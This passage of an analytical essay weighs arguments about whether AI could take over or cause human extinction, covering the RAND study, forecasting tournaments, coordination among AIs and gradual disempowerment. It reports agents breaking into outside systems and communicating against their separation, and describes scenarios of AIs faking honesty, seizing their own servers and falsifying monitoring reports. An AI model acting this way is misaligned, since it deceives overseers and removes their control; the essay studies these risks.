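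Robots are also much less developed than the AIs that would control them. *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (Aris Alexander, 2026) describes Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, as in early production. In a conversation with Kokotajlo reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil says he expects that by the end of 2027 AIs will be able to control robots that fold laundry and do other simple physical tasks at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and in his scenario it would design much better robots.

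In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), the physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh argues that scenarios in which AI kills everyone get the physical world wrong. He accepts that a machine could surpass the best humans. But he complains that writers spend tens of thousands of words on how AI becomes misaligned and only two or three vague paragraphs on how it kills everyone. In his view, they treat the world like a computer that can be hacked. He argues that moving enough material to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that preparations for a worldwide attack would be hard to conceal. He rejects the comparison with chess for the same reason, since chess players don't have to wait for materials to arrive.

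Kaveh is right that AI 2027 spends very little space on the killing, but his other objections fit it less well. Consensus-1's predecessors take over the world's existing supply chains with permission, starting about two years before the attack, and humans do much of the early building, so Consensus-1 doesn't have to copy those supply chains overnight. It doesn't have to hide its factories either, because governments asked for them. It must conceal only its intentions and the weapons themselves, and by then it has captured the institutions that would investigate. The scenario is less vulnerable to arguments about logistics, but only because it assumes that people hand over nearly everything first.

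In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), the programmer George Hotz, whose company makes driver-assistance hardware, raises more practical objections to a later scenario, AI 2040. They apply to any plan that needs a lot of hardware. He says that suppliers send the wrong part, components fall short of their specifications, and devices fail at random after twenty minutes. A ship from China takes three weeks, and a more intelligent customer would wait just as long. Making a chip takes three months, and replacing humans would not speed it up because they are barely involved.

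A three-month wait for finished chips limits how fast engineers can learn, but not how many chips a factory makes, because the factory can start new ones every day. An engineer who has to see each finished chip before improving the design gets about four attempts a year, or perhaps ten between the end of 2027 and mid-2030. A superintelligence might learn much more from each attempt and try many designs at once. Hotz's examples are good evidence against a takeover in weeks, but much weaker evidence against one over several years. He thinks machines will probably succeed humanity in the long run.

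In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, disputes that the scenario's final attack would work. He leaves aside when superintelligence will arrive and whether it would be dangerous by default. By 2029 the people in the scenario have cures for most diseases, yet they seem to have gained hardly any protection against a biological attack. Buterin argues that if AI improves medicine and detection that much, killing everyone becomes harder too. A defender of the scenario could reply that Consensus-1 also controls the defences, but it would not control any that people had built and run without it.

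### Whether an AI could kill everyone

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026) that he has never seen people who predict human extinction explain with any sophistication how a superintelligence with a motive to kill everyone would do it. He thinks they know little about how wars work.

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, had tried to fill this gap the year before. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not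 whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

They examined three threats:

| Threat | Finding |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world |
| Pathogens | A plausible route to extinction, if the AI could also reach people who isolated themselves |
| Deliberate change to the climate | Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but far more potent industrial gases could make the Earth uninhabitable |

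The clearest result is that some people would survive a nuclear attack. There are not enough warheads to target everyone directly or to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The effects would be catastrophic, but the survivors might rebuild.

The last few people would be hard to kill with pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the population. To get below that number, an attack could miss only about one person in two million. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal, but the AI would still have to find isolated communities and kill them in some other way.

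Deliberately changing the climate would avoid this difficulty because it would affect people everywhere. It would take a smaller mass of potent greenhouse gases than the mass of plastic people make each year. But the AI would still have to produce the gases on an industrial scale and keep doing so without international monitors stopping it.

The team could not rule out two of the routes, so the hypothesis did not fully hold. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about and could not happen by accident. An AI would need the objective of causing extinction and three abilities: to control the physical systems that create the threat, to get human help and hide what it was doing, and to carry on once humans were no longer there to support it. Vermeer thinks people could plausibly build an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally.

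The last requirement explains why robots matter so much to this dispute. An AI that killed everyone in 2026 would soon lose its electricity and would have nobody to replace its broken chips. Consensus-1 waits until 2030 partly because by then it no longer needs people.

Critics of the study reply that it considers the wrong order of events. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI could likewise take control first and then cause extinction by any method, over any number of years. The critics also see no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three threats RAND chose, or would need robots for tasks it could pay people to do.

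Their point about order seems right, and it makes the 800,000 survivors much less reassuring. Scattered survivors who could rebuild if left alone would have much worse prospects with an AI in charge of the planet. However, the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb more cities. Rotterdam shows that an attacker with overwhelming force needs to kill few people, but it doesn't show how an AI would get that force. Humans could also lose control without going extinct. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects humans to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment, but he says only that most people could then die.

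### Forecasts of extinction

Many people have made numerical forecasts of extinction, though Vermeer's team doubted that such forecasts were much use to policymakers. The most systematic were made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. 89 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records of forecasting world events) and 80 experts on various risks spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another.

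The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were about 2% and 12%. Both groups therefore considered such a catastrophe several times more likely than extinction. Superforecasters who gave low numbers often mentioned that remote populations would be hard to reach, that AI depends on people to maintain its hardware, and that humans would probably notice a threat and respond. People who gave higher numbers expected more capable AI sooner and thought it might well pursue its own goals.

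The months of argument barely brought the two sides closer. For a follow-up published in 2024, the institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. After weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The groups were much closer on a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the dispute was therefore about how quickly AI could transform the world.

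The superforecasters' low odds on AI at the Mathematical Olympiad also came from this tournament, and the experts did only somewhat better, at 8.6%. The institute checked the questions that had come due by 2025 and found no clear difference in accuracy between people who feared extinction and people who did not. Both groups had underestimated AI, so their 2022 forecasts probably assumed slower progress than has occurred, which makes them a weaker guide to what either group would think now.

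Some people inside the AI companies give far higher numbers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at over 10%. That is more than three times the tournament's expert median, which covers a period about eight times as long. Axios also reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, and that Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20%. Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gives perhaps 20% for misaligned AI ending normal life within a year. His figure also includes enslavement and the side effects of events such as a major war.

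Hubinger's number is one person's judgement, and Axios notes that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The number also combines several questions. For AI to kill everyone deliberately, someone must build an AI capable of it, the AI must try, and the attempt must succeed. The chance of all three cannot be higher than the chance that an attempt would succeed, so anyone who gives 10% for a deliberate killing must think an attempt would have at least a 10% chance of success. A low forecast sets no upper limit on that chance. Someone could give 0.38% because they doubt that AI could kill everyone, or because they are confident that it would never try.

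## Rival AIs, human defences and the handover of control

AIs might fight on both sides of a war between AI and humanity. Many companies and governments run their own AIs, and people who came under attack would use whichever ones they still trusted. The outcome would depend on how many AIs joined the attack, how many resisted it, and how much of the economy and the armed forces people had already put under AI control.

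### Whether one AI could outgrow the rest of the world

In Bostrom's scenario, a single AI gets so far ahead that other AIs hardly matter. The economist Robin Hanson has disputed this since 2008, when he debated Yudkowsky online. He argues that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements made in many different places. A firm that finds one soon sells products that use it, loses staff to rivals and sees others copy its methods. The firm also relies on thousands of other people's inventions. To outgrow the world from a small start, an AI would have to improve itself faster than everyone else together could improve their own AIs. Hanson sees little in the history of technology to suggest that one discovery could give a small project such a lead.

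The Industrial Revolution supports Hanson's view up to a point. Britain industrialised first, but its machines and methods spread, and it never produced much more than a tenth of the world's output. Yet it came to rule about a quarter of the world's land, because it could conquer people who lacked its weapons, ships and money without outgrowing the rest of the world combined. It did not conquer the other industrial powers, though, and Hanson argues that an ambitious AI would face rivals of that kind.

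*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a similar dispute about whether AI could let one country dominate the others. Some analysts worry that AI could find an enemy's hidden submarines and missile launchers, leaving the enemy unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and others expect spies to steal any advantage soon.

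How much a lead matters depends largely on the pace of progress. If all research ran ten times faster, as Amodei guesses it might in biology, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. That would help in a war but would seldom decide it. At MIRI's rate of two centuries of progress a week, a lead of a few days would be overwhelming.

### Whether AIs would side with one another

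Effective accelerationists, members of a movement that began online in 2022 and wants AI to advance as fast as possible, expect many competing AIs to keep one another in check, as rival firms and states do. LeCun argues that if someone built a dangerous AI, larger and better-funded groups could build AIs to stop it, much as police stop criminals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously, but it also favours letting many parties keep access to the most advanced AI, to prevent a few people from gaining too much power.

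Police succeed partly because criminals are few and poorly equipped. AIs that policed other AIs would need to be at least roughly as capable as those they policed. Even that might not be enough against some weapons, such as engineered pandemics, because defenders could stop most of them and still have to deal with one that got through.

In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many stories about AI and other military technology. He thinks it fails if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to work together, because then the AIs that people were counting on for defence would join the attack. The AIs could easily communicate by opening email accounts. People could shut down any AIs they caught helping the enemy, but they would then struggle to make much use of their own servers and robots.

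Karnofsky takes this coordination for granted. Shared origins would make it more likely, because copies of one model have the same goals and flaws and can predict what the others will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that a few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that even separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways. The same fault could therefore appear in many places at once. If that fault were a misaligned goal, a defender's own AIs might share it.

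AIs with different goals could still agree to take over together if each expected to gain more from a share of the world than from continued obedience. Two AIs strike such a bargain in AI 2027. But their different goals would also give them reasons to betray one another. An AI that revealed the plot might gain more from grateful humans than from its partners, if it believed that humans would keep their promises. AIs' lack of legal rights, which Grace describes, would make those promises harder to believe.

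A split among the AIs helps humans only if the loyal ones can win. Developers who take fewer precautions may build more capable AIs sooner, which would leave the loyal AIs less capable than their rivals. People would also have to trust the loyal AIs enough to give them access to networks and weapons. Nobody can yet reliably tell loyal AIs from disloyal ones, so giving out that access more freely would also give disloyal AIs more of it.

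There is now some evidence that AIs can cooperate with each other. In 2026, AI agents (AIs that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports METR's investigation of the best-known case, which involved agents from OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work and shared discoveries. Some ran experiments that put their own test scores at risk because the results might help the group.

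So AIs can organise themselves without permission, and keeping them apart is harder than it sounds. However, these agents all came from one company and were working together to beat a test they had all been set, so the incident doesn't show whether one company's AIs would join another's against both companies.

### Power-seeking in aggregate

AIs could disempower humanity without coordinating. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) sets out an argument whose fifth premise, of six, is that misaligned power-seeking will scale, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Misaligned power-seeking means AIs gaining or keeping power in ways their designers did not intend. He says "in aggregate" because many AIs could each take some money, computing power or influence, with no common plan, until humans had too little left to recover. He notes that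 chimpanzees are similarly disempowered, although no single person or institution rules the world.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so Carlsmith's fifth already supposes that AIs have sought power and caused more than a trillion dollars of damage. He gave it a probability of 40%. Because motive is already assumed, this figure is much closer than most forecasts to an estimate of ability alone. It is not quite the chance that a determined attempt would succeed, since some of the attempts he has in mind would be clumsy ones by fairly weak AIs. With his numbers for the other premises, the whole argument came out at about 5% by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%.

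Carlsmith did not give a higher estimate partly because a trillion dollars of damage, the cost of several very destructive hurricanes, is far less than the loss of everything. Weaker AIs are also more likely to misbehave where people can catch and correct them. He calls these early failures "warning shots" and thinks humanity's efforts to correct them might well be enough.

Carlsmith doesn't go lower mainly because he doubts that warnings would be enough. People can recognise a problem without being able to solve it. If developers penalise an AI for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable AIs will be better at predicting which attempts would fail, so warnings may become rarer as the danger grows. Some developers will also continue despite the warnings, for profit or because they think the risk is small. Carlsmith points to climate change as a precedent. Scientists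 first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and reached broad agreement in the 1980s, but emissions continued.

The first responses to the 2026 incidents fit both sides of his estimate. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators similar access. Neither promise stopped a company from training more capable models.

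### Giving AIs control

An AI would have less resistance to overcome if people had already put it in charge. In a 2022 essay, Cotra described how this could happen at an imaginary company called Magma. Magma trains a model, Alex, to do many kinds of work on a computer, and rewards it when human reviewers approve of the results. Alex learns to do whatever earns approval, which includes appearing honest. The company then runs many copies of Alex to do research, and they improve technology and their own successors until people can no longer follow the work. Once the copies control so much that human approval no longer matters, their training doesn't guarantee that they will keep seeking it. Cotra assumed that companies would race one another and take only the more obvious precautions.

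The researcher Carl Shulman gave a longer account of the later steps in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his account, the decisive struggle may happen inside the AI company. AIs that write its software and guard its networks could take control of the servers they run on and of the reports that staff use to monitor them. Outsiders would notice no change. AIs would go on designing factories and robots, and governments would buy military robots because their rivals were buying them. The AIs could then seize power much as an army does in a coup.

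Carlsmith uses a thought experiment to explain why people might hand over so much control to AIs they didn't fully trust. Suppose scientists bred chimpanzees cleverer than any human, and the chimpanzees would design vaccines or win elections for anyone who gave them the right rewards. Even people who knew the chimpanzees might one day seize power would be tempted to use them in a pandemic, and politicians who refused their help would lose to rivals who accepted it.

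Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that armies will not hand over control so readily. He describes three ways an AI could get hard power, meaning control over people and territory by physical force. It could take over existing weapons, build its own, or persuade or threaten armed forces into standing down. His objections to the first draw on his experience as a US Army company commander responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

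The US military has more than 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its equipment, which is physically guarded and not connected to the internet. Today's drones mostly have human pilots, and people have to switch them on or load them onto catapults. The military is also slow to change. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the systems that control nuclear weapons used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Steckler accepts that an AI might overcome any one of these obstacles but thinks it unlikely to overcome all of them. He also expects the world to become more alert to the danger in the meantime.

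This is a strong argument against a takeover in the next few years by AIs that have escaped onto the internet, but it is weaker over a longer period. The steps are not independent, so multiplying their odds, which gives about 3% for five steps with even odds, can understate the chance that all of them succeed. An AI that could design excellent military robots might also be good at persuading generals to buy them, and a war could lead armies both to buy more robots and to check them less carefully. The cavalry example also shows that armed forces can change quickly in wartime. The United States had horse units in the early 1940s, yet it built about 300,000 aircraft by the end of the Second World War.

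Rendall and colleagues expect a race between the United States and China to speed up the automation of warfare. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating decisions to launch nuclear weapons. So even a slow, cautious military may automate something very dangerous if it fears losing. But in Cotra's and Shulman's accounts, AI would have to control so much force that the remaining human soldiers could not take back control, and no army is close to that in 2026.

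### What control of computers would give an AI

In September 2026 Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AIs like the one in the OpenAI incident could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He had in mind a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled remotely, and said it might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that several security specialists were unconvinced. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies that a single takeover is hard to imagine. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said an ordinary botnet costs little to run, whereas a swarm of AIs needs models and a lot of computing power. A company can cut off a swarm that uses its models, and someone still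 has to pay for the computing if the swarm uses models that anyone can download.

Lee's limit is real, since hijacked home routers cannot run an advanced AI. But a swarm that broke into datacentres could steal the computing power it needed. It also wouldn't have to control every network. Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, thinks agents could have a worldwide effect by compromising a few widely used software providers.

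The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February before the incidents came to light, concludes that current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would let them permanently escape human control. It says agents lose track of long tasks and cannot reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent servers. It also says the length of task they can complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, they would be able to complete tasks more than two and a half times as long by December as in February.

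Some of the detail is therefore out of date, including the finding that AIs had shown only simple forms of these abilities, and only in the laboratory. The overall judgement has held up better, because people stopped the agents and there was no catastrophic harm. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. This weakens the incident as evidence of how the company's ordinary products behave, but not as evidence of what such AIs can do.

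In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up and Bengio co-chairs, published a newer assessment, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio says loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three came together in a real system over the summer. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it finds that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents, especially as they become more capable.

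Even if Amodei turns out to be right, controlling a botnet would not be the same as governing. AIs that controlled most of the world's computers could steal money, read private messages, impersonate officials and run more copies of themselves. They could interrupt payments, electricity and food deliveries, and threaten to do it again. They could not make a soldier in an offline tank obey them, or keep a power station supplied with fuel and spare parts without human workers. People could also disconnect machines, though this would be enormously disruptive. Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars would be less than 1% of what the world produces in a year, and less than the $1 trillion that Carlsmith's fifth premise starts from.

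But tanks and soldiers also need fuel and food, and modern supply chains run on computers. An attack could leave armies intact but unable to operate for long. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. That would be a disaster, but to rule, the AIs would still need people or robots to enforce their orders. Whether they could take power therefore depends largely on what humans have already handed over to them.

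### Losing control without a fight

Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* describes two ways people could lose control. In the gradual one, people use AI to pursue things they can measure, such as profits or the number of reported crimes, because those are easier to train for than what they really want. The measurements keep improving while the world serves human purposes less and less, and people slowly lose the ability to change course. This could happen even if no AI wanted to defeat anybody. In the sudden one, some AIs have learned to seek influence and behave well as long as that helps them gain it. Then a war or some other shock disrupts society, many of these AIs stop cooperating at about the same time, and humans cannot recover. Karnofsky's scenario resembles the sudden version.

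*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) develops the slower possibility, arguing that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if humans adopt them. As AI replaces people in these roles, that dependence weakens. A firm that keeps humans in charge may lose to one that doesn't, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change can encourage the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money lobbying for laws that let them replace more.

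One objection is that humans would still own the companies and elect the governments. Shareholders could dismiss managers who followed an AI's advice against their interests, and voters could tax AI companies or require humans to make certain decisions. Pensioners keep their property and votes without working, so people don't have to be economically useful to have power. The handover would also be slow and public enough for people to notice some of it.

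The objection shows that gradual disempowerment is avoidable, but only if owners and voters can tell what is going wrong and agree on a remedy. They might rely on AIs to explain both the problem and the remedy. A country that restricted AI on its own could also fall behind its rivals, so its voters might have to choose between losing control to machines and losing it to other countries. Pensioners' rights rest on laws that working people and their governments have so far had reasons to uphold. If most soldiers and officials were AIs, a vote would count only as long as those AIs, or whoever controlled them, respected the result.
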